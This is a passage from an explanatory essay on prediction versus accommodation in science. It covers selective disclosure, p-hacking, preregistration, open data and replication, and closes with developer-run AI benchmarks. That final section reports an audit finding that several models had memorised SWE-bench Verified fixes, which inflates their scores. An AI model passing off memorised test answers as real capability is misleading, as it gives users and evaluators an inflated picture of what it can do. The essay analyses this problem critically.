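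Their ratio eventually falls below 1, because they keep the true claim's chance at 0.9 however many analyses the scientist runs. In Ruth's case a working bacterium also gets more chances to succeed, so the ratio approaches 1 but never goes below it. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that the relevant count is the effective number of independent attempts. Twenty slightly different analyses of the same barley plots give fewer than twenty chances to be lucky, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

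Other people may also have made the hidden attempts. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (Chen 2025) describes this as a problem of limited attention. Even if every economist settled on a theory before looking at the data, readers would have time only for the most striking results. In the paper's simplest model, they end up reading about the same theory that a single economist would have chosen after seeing all the data. Barnes's example of a crowd guessing coin tosses raises the same problem. If nineteen other agronomists tried their own soil bacteria and only Ruth's success reached the journals, her readers have less reason to believe her result than she does, even if she ran a single honest trial.

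### The rule behind a disclosure

The strength of a published trial depends on how it was selected, not only on how many others were hidden. Suppose readers know that Ruth ran five trials but have seen only one, a success. If she picked that trial at random and would have published it whatever the result, the ratio is still 18. If she looked for a success and published the first she found, the ratio is 4.4. If she publishes every success, readers can infer that the other four trials failed, and the five results together are about 450 to 1 against the bacterium.

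The published paper could be identical in each case, so readers have to consider what Ruth would have published if the results had been different. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models this kind of situation, where someone can run extra experiments in private and choose which outcomes to show. It distinguishes a reader's "naive belief", which she forms by taking the disclosed results at face value, from the belief she should have once she considers that there may be undisclosed results. A naive reader of Ruth's paper would use 18 in all three cases.

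Readers usually don't know how many trials there were. Suppose the farmer is 90 per cent sure that Ruth ran only one trial but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she ran twenty and hid the rest. It would be wrong to average the ratios of 18 and 1.6. The farmer should average the probabilities of the report, first for a working bacterium and then for a useless one:

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.64) ≈ 8.3.

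Her 10 per cent suspicion therefore more than halves the ratio. Ruth may be unlikely to run twenty trials, but if the bacterium is useless, twenty trials would produce at least one success far more often than one trial would.

### When silence is evidence

Economists have an argument that Ruth can't hide her failures for long, even if she chooses what to disclose. Suppose every seed company has an official quality score between 0 and 100. A company can show its score or keep quiet, but it can't forge one. At first, buyers assume that a silent company is average, so companies with above-average scores gain by showing them. Buyers then lower their opinion of the companies that are still silent, and the better ones among those gain by showing their scores too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by showing its score.

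Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. It holds only if companies care how they compare with others, buyers are suspicious of silence, and everyone knows that the companies have scores. In 1985 Ronald Dye analysed the case where a company might have no score and can't prove that it has none. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) puts it, a company with poor results can then "pretend to have no evidence".

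Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half the companies have none. A company with a score of 30 can stay silent and let buyers assume it was never tested. Buyers will think better of silent companies than they would under complete unravelling, because many of those companies really have no score. Companies with scores above about 41 will disclose them, and the others will stay silent. If only one company in ten has no score, the threshold for disclosure falls to about 24.

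The farmer can apply the same reasoning to Ruth's silence. Suppose Ruth publishes successes and hides failures. If the farmer knows that a trial has finished, silence counts 9.5 to 1 against the bacterium, the same as an admitted failure. If she thinks there was a 50 per cent chance that Ruth ran a trial, silence counts 1.8 to 1 against it. At 10 per cent, it hardly counts. An announced prediction can therefore help readers even when no result follows, because they know what to look for and can ask why it never appeared. Karl never told anyone he would record ripening dates, so nobody will notice if he abandons his results.

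Ruth might also have stayed silent because writing up a failed trial takes months. Such costs can also stop unravelling short, according to *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), though *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that they must outweigh the benefits of speaking. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that people who would rather not stand out from others may reveal some of what they know, or nothing. Unravelling fails most completely if Ruth can fake her data, because she can then report a failed trial as a success instead of staying silent about it.

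### Searching within one trial

A researcher can also get many chances of success from a single set of data, as in Mayo's infant-care example. When the aim is a statistically significant result, people call this p-hacking. Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, imagine a trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks. The scientist finds no benefit overall, so she looks at men and women separately, then at young and old, and still finds nothing. When she divides the patients by both age and sex, she finds that young men who took the drug had fewer heart attacks than young men who took a placebo.

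In a second version of the story, she predicts in advance that the drug will help young men, enrols only them and gets exactly the same figures. Most people would find this more convincing. Hitzig and Stegenga trace the difference to how we describe the evidence. If the evidence is that young men did better on the drug, both trials seem to provide it. But we could also describe the first trial's result as a benefit in at least one of several groups, which was much more likely to happen by chance. They compare this with a woman called Tamara being struck by lightning twice, which was extremely improbable for her in particular but almost certain to happen to somebody.

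One objection is that the vaguer description throws away information, because we know which group benefited. Hitzig and Stegenga reply that a description should include only details relevant to the hypothesis, and that nobody would mention the colour of a coin-tosser's socks. This reply is incomplete, because the patients' age and sex are obviously relevant to a hypothesis about young men. A better answer is that the scientist would have proposed a different hypothesis if old women had benefited. Kamitani and Shirakawa make this point when they say that the proper comparison involves all the hypotheses she might have chosen, not just the one she chose.

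Hitzig and Stegenga argue that p-hacking makes it easier to find support for a hypothesis whether it is true or false, so it isn't always harmful. Its effect on the evidence depends on which of these two chances increases more. They reach the same conclusion using Akaike's score, the safeguard against overfitting, since a search adds adjustable quantities but can also improve the fit.

Repeating one test until it succeeds, as Ruth did, always lowers the likelihood ratio. But searching through different analyses can raise it if the original analysis was badly chosen. Suppose the heart drug helps only young men, so an analysis of all patients together would detect a benefit 10 per cent of the time. If the drug is useless, that analysis would still show a benefit by luck 5 per cent of the time, so a positive result has a ratio of 2. Now suppose the scientist tests young men, old men, young women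 and old women separately. She has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit among young men, and each group the drug doesn't help has a 5 per cent chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one group shows a benefit is 0.91 if the drug helps young men and 0.19 if it is useless, which gives a ratio of about 4.9. If she had predicted the benefit for young men and tested only them, a positive result would have had a ratio of 18.

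Hitzig and Stegenga also count p-hacking as beneficial when it increases people's confidence in something true. That standard is less useful to readers, who don't yet know whether the hypothesis is true and have to decide how much to trust the method. For most of the paper, they also assume that everyone knows which analyses the scientist ran. They regard hiding some analyses as a more obvious fault, and readers of a published success usually have to worry about that one.

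### Where accommodation and prediction break even

The main worry about Karl's report is that he could have found some hypothesis to fit almost anything. Let a be the chance that he would end up with a good fit even if his hypothesis were false. To keep the comparison simple, suppose his data are genuine and a true hypothesis is as likely to fit them as it is to produce a reported success for Ruth. Karl's report is then stronger than Ruth's if

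a < 0.05 + 0.95f.

If Ruth would never misreport a failure, Karl needs a to be below 0.05. That limit rises to nearly 0.10 if f is 0.05, and to 0.24 if f is 0.2. The limit is lower if Karl might also fake his data. For example, if f is 0.05 for Ruth and Karl has a 2 per cent chance of dishonestly turning a poor fit into a good one, a has to be below about 0.08.

These numbers are easier to judge if we think of a as the result of trying several hypotheses, each with a 5 per cent chance of fitting by luck. If Karl tries two, a is 0.0975, which weakens his report exactly as much as a 5 per cent chance of misreporting a failure weakens Ruth's. If he tries five, Ruth would have to misreport 19 per cent of her failures for the two reports to be equally strong, and if he tries ten, 37 per cent. Outright fraud is probably not that common, so flexibility is likely to be the more serious problem for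 a theorist with many hypotheses to choose from. But if Ruth has hidden four failed trials, she has had as many chances as Karl had with five hypotheses, and prediction gives her no advantage.

Some accommodators have very little flexibility. The woman who measured her desk, for example, could not have fitted a width of 150 centimetres to a 120-centimetre desk. For her a is close to zero, so even a slight risk of faking makes her accommodated result stronger evidence than a prediction.

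Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, analyse a case at the other extreme, in which a murder suspect has a motive to invent a story. The case is hypothetical but closely follows one in which Thompson advised the defence. Police saw the defendant running from a park where someone had just stabbed a drug dealer, and the dealer's blood was on the defendant's clothes. He says he was only a witness and the killer was a huge Samoan man. About 1 per cent of the local population are Pacific Islanders. Laboratory tests find an unknown person's DNA at the scene, with a profile about 300 times as probable for a Samoan as for someone from another ethnic group.

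The authors assume that a guilty man who didn't know about the DNA report would have a 5 per cent chance of inventing a Samoan killer, while one who had heard that it pointed to a Samoan would certainly do so. They combine this with the other evidence, which by itself makes him 97 per cent likely to be guilty. The probability of guilt falls to 36 per cent if he told his story without knowing about the report, but stays above 90 per cent if he knew.

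The defendant's prediction is so valuable in the first case because he had no influence over the DNA laboratory. This meant f was close to zero, and the only question was whether he could have adjusted his story to fit the result. Mortera and Thompson, like Dellsén, warn that new evidence can be weaker than old when the people who collect or interpret it know which result would support a theory.

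### Looking for the best idea

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, defends accommodation on different grounds. He argues that researchers often want to find the best idea, such as the most profitable investment strategy, more than they want an unbiased measure of how good it is. Suppose there are 100 strategies whose real quality varies as much as the errors in measuring it, and theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. On a scale where real quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the strategy with the best past results will appear to score about 3.5, but its real score will be about 1.8. That is still much better than a strategy picked in advance, which scores 0 on average.

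The choice between prediction and accommodation is harder when some theories are better than others. Like Maher, Chen thinks that making people predict helps to expose bad methods, an effect he calls Darwinian Learning. But people who look at the data first can use it to improve their ideas, an effect he calls Statistical Learning. Accommodation is the better policy when Statistical Learning is the larger effect.

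In one of Chen's examples, measurement error is twice as large as the variation in real quality, good theories rule out the worst 98 per cent of ideas in advance, and bad theories rule out none. Published ideas are then 30 per cent worse if researchers look at the data first than if they don't. If good theories rule out only the worst 75 per cent, the two approaches do equally well, and with weaker theories looking first is better. Better data also favour looking first. Chen thinks looking first is better in modern economics, where data sets are huge and, in his view, most theories are of similar quality. He cites his earlier study, in which stock-trading strategies from peer-reviewed papers did no better after publication than strategies found simply by searching the data.

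Chen's argument is convincing for an investor who must pick something and wants the best available. It helps the farmer less, because she wants to know whether Ruth's bacterium works at all, and an exaggerated measurement could persuade her to buy something useless. Chen also assumes that the measurement errors are honest. If researchers had invented some of the results, a rule that selects the highest result would tend to select the invented ones. Even with honest errors, he says, his analysis matters only if someone eventually tests the chosen theory against data that became available after the research ended.

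## Preregistration and independent checks

In 2011 a prestigious journal published nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem that seemed to show people sensing events before they happened. Many psychologists concluded that something was wrong with their field's usual methods, and some of them proposed preregistration, which was already familiar from clinical trials. To preregister a study, a researcher puts her hypothesis and her plans for data collection and analysis in a dated public record before she collects or sees the data. Readers can then check whether she made a reported prediction in advance.

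### Choi's reply to Dellsén

Choi argues that preregistered predictions share the advantage Dellsén claims for accommodation. If Ruth preregisters her barley trial, she commits herself to a number of plots and a statistical test before she sows anything. When three late plots spoil her result, she can't drop them without departing from a plan that anyone can read. She can also submit the plan to a journal as a Registered Report. The journal then reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result, so she no longer needs the barley to ripen early in order to publish. The repositories that hold such plans often hold raw data too, which other people can search for signs of fabrication.

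The plan itself does nothing to prevent fabrication. It fixes how Ruth will use her ripening dates, but she still records them, and she could follow the plan exactly while writing 14 July for a plot that ripened on the 20th. *Open science practices in IWO psychology*, a commentary on research in work psychology, points out that reformers developed such practices to reduce questionable habits, like reporting only the hypotheses that succeeded, not to prevent fraud.

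A reviewer told Choi that open data, not preregistration, work against fraud. Choi accepts this in a footnote but thinks a correlation is enough. Journals that require preregistration often require open data too, and the dispute with Dellsén is about whether a prediction indicates that the data are trustworthy, not whether it makes them so.

That reply helps a reader who knows only that Ruth preregistered. But most readers can check whether her data are open, and once they know that, they learn nothing more from the correlation. Karl can post his raw data too, and if both do, Dellsén can repeat his argument, because only Ruth had a particular result to hope for. Choi has shown that a preregistered prediction with open data may be more trustworthy than an accommodation without open data, but that comparison does not hold other things equal.

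Choi admits to "slightly redefining" the debate by comparing accommodation only with preregistered predictions, and defends this by arguing that scientific norms are changing. More than 300 journals now accept Registered Reports, and randomization was once unusual too. Dellsén does not mention preregistration in the published version of his paper, and he has apparently not replied to Choi.

Choi's case is stronger for manipulation. Suppose that, without a plan, Ruth would report 12 per cent of her failures as successes, 10 per cent by dropping plots or switching tests and 2 per cent by inventing dates. Her reported success would then have a likelihood ratio of about 5.6. A plan that stopped all the dropping and switching would raise it to about 13. Karl, using genuine data, could try three hypotheses and still have the stronger report if Ruth had no plan, but he would fall behind after trying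 two if she had one. A plan can therefore reverse the comparison without preventing any invention of dates, provided that most misreporting is manipulation and the plan stops it.

Other safeguards limit different powers over the evidence.

| Safeguard | Bringing about the outcome | Recording the data | Scoring the result | Deciding what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | No limit | No limit | Limited if the plan is precise | Slightly limited |
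| Registered Report | Slightly limited | No limit | Limited | Mostly removed |
| Open raw data | No limit | Abuse is easier to detect | Readers can rescore | No limit |
| Blind analysis | No limit | Limited if the recorder is blind too | Limited | No limit |
| Data from an independent party | Mostly removed | Removed | Removed if others also score | Removed if others may publish |
| Replication by others | Removed for the new study | Removed for the new study | Removed for the new study | Removed for the new study |

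### Whether researchers follow their plans

In 2011 Simmons and colleagues simulated a few of the choices that a preregistered plan is meant to rule out, such as switching between two outcomes, adding more observations and dropping one of three conditions. These choices are common in psychology, and together they raised the chance of a false positive from 5 per cent to over 60. Ruth would run about the same risk if she ran eighteen trials of a useless bacterium and published only a success.

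Many plans leave such choices open. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz's paper for a 2026 conference, reviews the evidence. Van den Akker and colleagues examined the plans behind 300 psychology papers and found that many lacked detail and that undisclosed deviations were frequent. In another study, they found that about half of preregistered experiments did not report every hypothesis in the plan. Claesen and colleagues checked 27 early preregistered studies, and only one disclosed all its deviations. Some gaps are unintentional. Researchers who observed a Dutch clinical trial noticed that the investigators made certain decisions without realizing there was an alternative, so they could not have preregistered those decisions.

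Clinical trials have had registers for longer, but investigators still depart from what they registered. *From registration to publication*, a study of 168 registered Dutch trials, found that 129 had been published by September 2016. Of those, 84 per cent kept their original hypothesis, 80 per cent kept their main outcome and 55 per cent reached the planned number of patients. Only 39 per cent did all three. Recruiting too few patients is often bad luck, but a changed main outcome is more worrying because the investigators may have changed it after seeing which outcome looked good.

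It is harder to establish whether preregistered studies produce fewer false positives. In 2019 Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64 per cent of preregistered psychology papers and 79 per cent of others, and the typical effect in the preregistered papers was less than half as large. But the preregistered group included Registered Reports, which may account for some of the difference. Van den Akker and colleagues later compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not, and found no good evidence that preregistration had prevented p-hacking. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues analysed 15,992 test results and concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can reduce p-hacking.

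Kaplan and Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Registration became compulsory around 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Registration is probably part of the reason, but later trials may also have tested new drugs against better existing care, which is harder to improve on.

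Daniel Lakens, a psychologist who advocates preregistration, argues that nobody can yet properly test whether preregistration reduces bias, because many plans are vague and many researchers deviate from them. He may be right, but a farmer deciding whether to trust Ruth has to judge preregistration as people practise it now.

Supporters of preregistration lost one piece of evidence in 2024, when a journal retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues. The paper had reported that preregistration and other rigorous practices helped them make highly replicable discoveries. Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected that the study defined replicability in unusual ways and had no control group, so it could not show what had caused the high replicability. They also found that Protzko and colleagues had not preregistered their main claim about the benefits of these practices. The case shows that even advocates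 of preregistration can publish an unregistered claim in a study that readers take to be preregistered, and that someone has to compare the paper with the plan to find out. It doesn't show that preregistration fails.

A dishonest researcher can also run the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. Douglas and Magnus's third scientist used the same trick, except that here the plan also has an official date stamp.

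### Registered studies that disappear

A public register gives readers a list of studies to look for. Choi connects this with Maher's view that a successful prediction is evidence of a reliable method. Readers can judge a method by its record only if they can see its failures, and a laboratory's registered plans include some that never led to a paper.

Ensinck and Lakens, in *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, followed up study plans that researchers had registered on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, by November 2017. At least four years later, the researchers had made 104 of 169 sampled studies public. Ensinck and Lakens estimate that 58 per cent of all 9,172 registered studies were public, which leaves 42 per cent missing. The reasons researchers gave most often were practical problems, such as lack of time or a change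 of job, followed by null results. Choi cites the study as finding that null results kept a quarter of all preregistrations unpublished. A quarter of the missing studies seems more likely, because practical problems were even more common and the two reasons together would otherwise account for more than the 42 per cent that were missing.

The missing results are weaker evidence than they would be if only failures went missing. Suppose 30 per cent of registered trials go unreported for practical reasons, whatever they found, and researchers withhold half of the remaining failures. If Ruth registered a trial and never reported it, the missing result would count about 1.9 to 1 against her bacterium, compared with 9.5 to 1 for an admitted failure. Without the register, though, the farmer might not have known about the trial at all. The repository helps by making private plans public after four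 years, whether or not the researcher has published anything.

### Rubin and Lakens on severity

Lakens thinks a preregistered plan lets other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely the hypothesis was to fail the test if it were false. He does not claim that the plan makes a result true. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, disagrees on two grounds.

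The first concerns Karl Popper, whose philosophy Lakens cites in support of preregistration. Popper measured severity differently from Mayo:

severity = P(e | h and b) / P(e | b),

where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. If early ripening has a probability of 0.9 on Ruth's hypothesis and 0.1 on background knowledge alone, the severity is 9. Nothing in the formula depends on how many analyses she tried or what she intended. Popper did require a "sincere" attempt to refute the hypothesis, but he meant that the predicted result should be improbable on background knowledge and should conflict with an accepted rival theory. He left the scientist's own bias to her colleagues, who would be eager to refute her. Rubin concludes that a record of her intentions does not help anyone assess this kind of severity.

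Popper is right about the formula if e is the fact that the barley ripened early. But the farmer has only Ruth's report that it did, and the probability of that report on background knowledge alone depends on how many ways Ruth had to produce it. So if e is the report, the plan matters to Popper's measure. Popper also relies on critics, who are more effective when they know what Ruth did.

Rubin's other argument concerns Mayo's version of severity and is harder to answer. Advocates describe preregistration as "a plan, not a prison", and allow researchers to depart from it for good reasons. Suppose Ruth planned to compare all her plots but leaves out a field that looks diseased. That may be sensible, but Mayo's severity depends on how often the whole procedure would go wrong over many imagined repetitions. In other repetitions the data would differ, and Ruth would find good reasons to make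 other changes. Nobody can list all of these changes, so nobody knows the procedure's rate of false positives. Rubin infers that severity is no easier to evaluate with such a flexible plan than with no plan.

Lakens does not appear to have replied to Rubin's paper directly, but in 2024 he addressed deviations from preregistered plans. He accepts them when they make the conclusion more valid, for example when the planned analysis rests on an assumption that turns out to be false. The plan is still useful because colleagues can see the change and criticize it. He and his co-authors also want plans to specify every decision in advance, ideally with code that analyses the data automatically.

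In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, Mayo (2026) supports Lakens. She calls severe testing a kind of "anti-deceit epistemology", in which institutions must let people audit claims. But she does not think a severe test always needs a plan. For example, when somebody dented her 1976 Camaro, she worked out what kind of car was responsible by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent, since practically nothing else could have left that shape.

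Rubin has shown that a reader can't calculate an exact error rate once Ruth has deviated from her plan, but the reader can still learn something from the plan. If Ruth reports the result both with and without the diseased field, the farmer can see whether the conclusion depends on leaving it out. Without a plan, the farmer would not know which analysis came first, or that there had been two. The plan helps in this way only if Ruth discloses the change or somebody checks, and the evidence from psychology suggests that many researchers don't disclose their changes.

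Mayo sees another tension, between preregistration and the use of likelihood ratios to measure evidence. Many people who use these ratios hold that only the probability of the actual data matters, so it makes no difference to them whether Ruth fixed the number of plots in advance or kept adding plots until she liked the result. If she publishes everything, this is less alarming than it sounds, because when both hypotheses give the data definite probabilities, the chance that a useless bacterium will ever reach a ratio of 18 in its favor is at most one in 18, however many plots she adds. But a reader who sees only what Ruth chose to report also has to consider what else she could have done, and the preregistered plan is evidence about that.

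*Why I like preregistration* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a benefit of planning that is unrelated to p-hacking. Its author first simulates data on the assumption that the effect exists, then tries out the analysis on them. If Ruth did this, she might discover before sowing any barley that ten plots are too few to detect a difference of three days.

### Choosing a favourable plan

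Even a perfect plan leaves Ruth free to choose the experiment. She may know that one variety of barley ripens early very easily, or that her bacterium does best in poor soil, and preregister a trial that uses that variety in poor soil. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". One of his examples is a drug trial that uses a sugar pill as its placebo. If the drug causes a dry mouth, patients can guess who received it, and their expectations may exaggerate its benefit. A placebo that also dries the mouth would make the test harder to pass.

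Another of his examples is less convincing. The cancer drug trastuzumab was designed to attack a particular tumour marker. Early trials enrolled only patients whose tumours carried that marker and found a large benefit, while a later trial in patients without enough of it found no significant benefit. Choosing patients with the marker made medical sense given how the drug works. The early trials supported a hypothesis about those patients, and would mislead only someone who took the result to apply to everybody.

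Maziarz, who is mainly concerned with whole fields, argues that journals prefer results that differ from what they have already published, so each team has a reason to preregister a slightly different design. Because design affects results, published results could contradict each other even if every team followed its plan honestly. Holzmeister and colleagues pooled 19 earlier projects in social science and found that variation in design affected results about as much as variation in analysis, and more than variation in the people studied.

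Preregistration at least lets readers see the design and ask why Ruth chose poor soil. They have to know enough about barley to ask.

### Registered Reports

Under the usual system, Ruth chooses which studies to submit, and editors choose among them after seeing the results. Nosek and Lakens (2014) complained in *Registered Reports* that this gave researchers few incentives to replicate earlier work or report negative results, and they offered the registered report format as a partial solution. Referees see the plan before the data exist, so they can also object to an unfairly easy test in time to change it.

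*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

Honest testing is very unlikely to produce a 96 per cent pass rate. If every true hypothesis passes and 5 per cent of false ones do, about 96 per cent of the hypotheses would have to be true. With less sensitive tests, even that would not be enough. Psychologists do not pick true hypotheses that reliably, and many of their studies are too small to detect every real effect.

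Bias may not explain the whole 52-point gap. Researchers may have used the new format for riskier ideas, or for replications of findings they doubted, and such hypotheses would succeed less often in any format. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to match Registered Reports closely with ordinary papers because there was still relatively little evidence that the format worked as intended.

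Parapsychology offers a comparison that partly avoids this problem. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* was reviewing study plans before the results were known, decades before psychologists adopted the practice. Wiseman and colleagues compared registered and unregistered papers from 17 years of the journal and found fewer positive results in the registered ones. If telepathy doesn't exist, none of the hypotheses were true, so authors can't have caused this difference by leaving the true ones unregistered. But the comparison is observational, and more careful researchers may have preferred to register.

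A Registered Report guarantees Ruth a paper whatever the results, which removes one motive for inventing data. She may still have a financial motive, such as owning shares in a company that sells the bacterium, and she can still invent data because she keeps the field notebook.

### Open data

Anyone can look for signs of fabrication in a published data file. In 2023 three behavioural scientists who run the blog Data Colada alleged that four papers by a Harvard professor and various co-authors contained fraudulent data. Their evidence was anomalies in the papers' Excel files. Choi mentions the case without judging the allegations. Fisher could test Mendel's counts because Mendel had published them, whereas Schön's investigators had few raw files to examine.

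Such checks work best against careless forgers. A more patient forger than Schön could have had a computer generate fresh noise for each curve instead of reusing the same noise. If Ruth wrote 14 July instead of 20 July for a few plots, inspecting her file won't reveal it as long as the false dates look plausible. Publishing the file also doesn't bring her data under Dellsén's exception for easily checked results, because readers can check her arithmetic but can't check her dates against the barley, which is gone.

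Open data also don't prevent selective disclosure. Ruth can run five trials and post every number from only the one that succeeded. A register of trials would reveal the other four, so preregistration and open data are more useful together.

### Blind analysis

Physicists often hide a result from themselves until they have decided how to analyse the data. Rogers (2022), in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, mentions that particle physics uses such methods against confirmation bias. In one common method, a computer adds a secret number to the result. If the true measurement is 9.3 and the secret number is 2.7, the team sees 12.0. They look for errors, decide which data to exclude and settle the analysis without knowing whether each choice moves the result towards the theory's prediction. The computer subtracts the 2.7 only after they have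 finished.

In 2010 a few members of the LIGO collaboration, which searches for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to the data. The others analysed it for months and drafted a paper before they learned that it was fake. The exercise tested whether the team could recognize a signal. It also meant that the analysts could not be sure an exciting result was real while they were deciding how to treat it.

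Ruth could use a simpler version, in which a colleague labels the plots with random numbers and keeps the list of which ones received the bacterium. Ruth then judges ripeness and decides which plots to exclude without knowing which decisions would help her. This would deal with the unintentional bias that may have affected Mendel's counts, and it resembles Wood's test of the N-ray observers. Preregistration and open data would not have helped the N-ray observers much, because they could have followed a plan and published every reading and still seen what they hoped to see.

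Blinding protects against deliberate fraud only if Ruth has no access to the list. If she holds it, or if treated plants are visibly greener, readers have to take her word that she did not know which plants were treated.

### Data from an independent party

Ruth can give up all control of the recording by having someone else run the trial. Le Verrier had no control over what Galle recorded when he looked for Neptune, and the murder suspect had none over the DNA laboratory's test of their story. Protein scientists routinely separate prediction from measurement in a competition called CASP, where teams predict the shapes of proteins that other laboratories have measured but not yet published. Similarly, outside evaluators test some AI models on questions the developers have not seen.

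An independent party can have a stake too. If Ruth's company pays a contractor to run the trial, the contractor may hope for more work. The contract may also let the company decide whether to publish, so readers could see only the successes even if all the measurements are sound.

Somebody also has to judge whether the prediction came true. Rogers notes that this is easy when the question is whether one country will invade another by the end of the year. In a specialized science, however, the people who understand the question well enough to judge it are often the predictor's competitors. He proposes a public database in which rival experts agree on the wording before they predict. In his made-up example, two groups of climate scientists disagree about how common large storms will be in the 2020s. They negotiate and agree to predict whether Kansas will have at least 300 tornadoes in 2024,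 and they may also agree on which published count to use. Neither side then has much room to reinterpret the result.

### Replication

When other researchers repeat a study, they take over all four powers for the new data. In a large project that repeated 100 psychology studies, fewer than half replicated, and the same was true of a similar project in cancer biology. In economics, about 61 per cent of replications succeeded, with effects on average 66 per cent as large as the originals. In experimental philosophy, around 70 per cent succeeded. Kvarven and colleagues compared pooled results from the published literature on 15 psychological effects with large, preregistered, multi-laboratory replications. The published literature gave a significantly larger effect for 12 of the 15.

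These rates don't measure fraud, because a study can also fail to replicate if the first result was lucky, the researchers tried many analyses, or the second team worked with different people. Replication protects readers from all of these problems without identifying which one occurred.

Who repeats the study matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Ruth would disguise any failure and a 95 per cent chance that she is honest. Her first reported success has a likelihood ratio of 9.3. If she repeats the trial and reports another success, the two together have a ratio of only about 16, because a dishonest Ruth would have reported success both times whatever happened. If a stranger with no stake repeats the trial instead and succeeds, the combined ratio is about 167. If the stranger fails, the two reports cancel almost exactly.

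An outside replicator may not be neutral, however, and the French physicists who confirmed N-rays were not. Replicators can also be biased against a result. Maziarz describes evidence that once a positive result is well known, journals become more eager to publish papers that contradict it, and some researchers choose their analyses to make the effect disappear. Early replications in pharmacology contradict the original trial more often than chance would explain. Some of these contradictions would occur without such bias, since the first trial to attract attention is often one whose result was inflated by luck. Still, a replicator who needs a negative result has the same motive to skew the evidence as the original predictor, so readers have the same reasons to want her plan and raw data.

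## Benchmark tests run by the developers of AI models

AI developers usually test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The same company often builds the model, sets up the test, scores the answers and writes the announcement. It has all the powers Ruth had over her barley, and it can usually repeat a test without waiting for another season.

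### Held-out questions as predictions

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Like Churchland's sonar networks, a model may memorize those examples, so developers keep some questions out of the training data and test the model on them afterwards. This held-out test has use-novelty even if people have known the answers for years, because nobody used those questions to build the model.

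In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026), Pizzochero and Ratti ask whether the answers really are predictions, using a definition adapted from Roger White. Training selects one setting of the parameters from all those the model's design allows. They classify only correct outputs, counting an output as an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and as a prediction if it did not.

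By this definition, every correct answer to a held-out question looks like a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti disagree, because they think training selects a model for the patterns in its examples and not for each example separately. They trained a small network to recognize breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on new images from that hospital and from a second one that stains its slides differently. The network rated a randomly chosen cancerous image as more suspicious than a healthy one 98 per cent of the time at the first hospital and 94 per cent at the second. Random guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time.

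They call the correct answers at the first hospital pure accommodations, since a network that relied on that hospital's stain would have done just as well there. The answers at the second hospital are a mixture of prediction and accommodation, because the network had learned what cancer looks like but not how the second hospital prepares its slides. This might seem to make every prediction in science partly an accommodation, but they reply that Einstein also relied on general principles he did not draw from data, whereas a network gets nearly everything from its examples.

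They also score each new image from 0 to 1 by its distance, in the network's internal representation, from the most similar training images. At the second hospital, the median score was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong, so it tended to fail on unfamiliar images. But typical scores were almost the same at both hospitals. Either the network had learned to ignore the stain, or the score doesn't capture the difference their argument depends on.

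If the network correctly reads new slides from the first hospital, that strongly supports the claim that it will read that hospital's slides well, as Howson's draws support a claim about the urn. It gives much less support to the claim that the network can recognize cancer anywhere. Developers often make this broader kind of claim in their announcements. A model may do well on a benchmark's held-out questions and still struggle with work that differs from them in ways nobody tested.

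### Test questions in the training data

Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer kept the test questions out of training. Pizzochero and Ratti point out that the training data of many popular models are not public, and compare this with Dellsén's remark that someone judging a theory may not know whether it predicted its data or was built to fit them.

The separation can also fail unintentionally. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks in which a model reads a bug report from one of 12 public software projects and tries to repair the code. Hidden tests then check the repair. But the projects' programmers have already fixed these bugs, and anyone collecting training data from the internet can pick up their fixes.

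OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which the company used GPT-5 to probe what three other models had memorized about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to draw out this material. Where a model seemed to have memorized a lot, the company also checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the official fix, or exact wording from the task, in some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's ID, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word.

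OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this raised anyone's score. As a simple illustration, suppose a model remembers the answers to a share c of the tasks and can solve a share p of the rest. Its score is

c + (1 − c)p.

A model that can really solve 60 per cent of such tasks, but remembers a quarter of the answers, scores 70 per cent.

In the audit, software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and judged about 82 of them (59.4 per cent) to be seriously flawed. For example, some of the hidden tests rejected any repair that didn't use a function name the bug report never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up roughly 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84 per cent.

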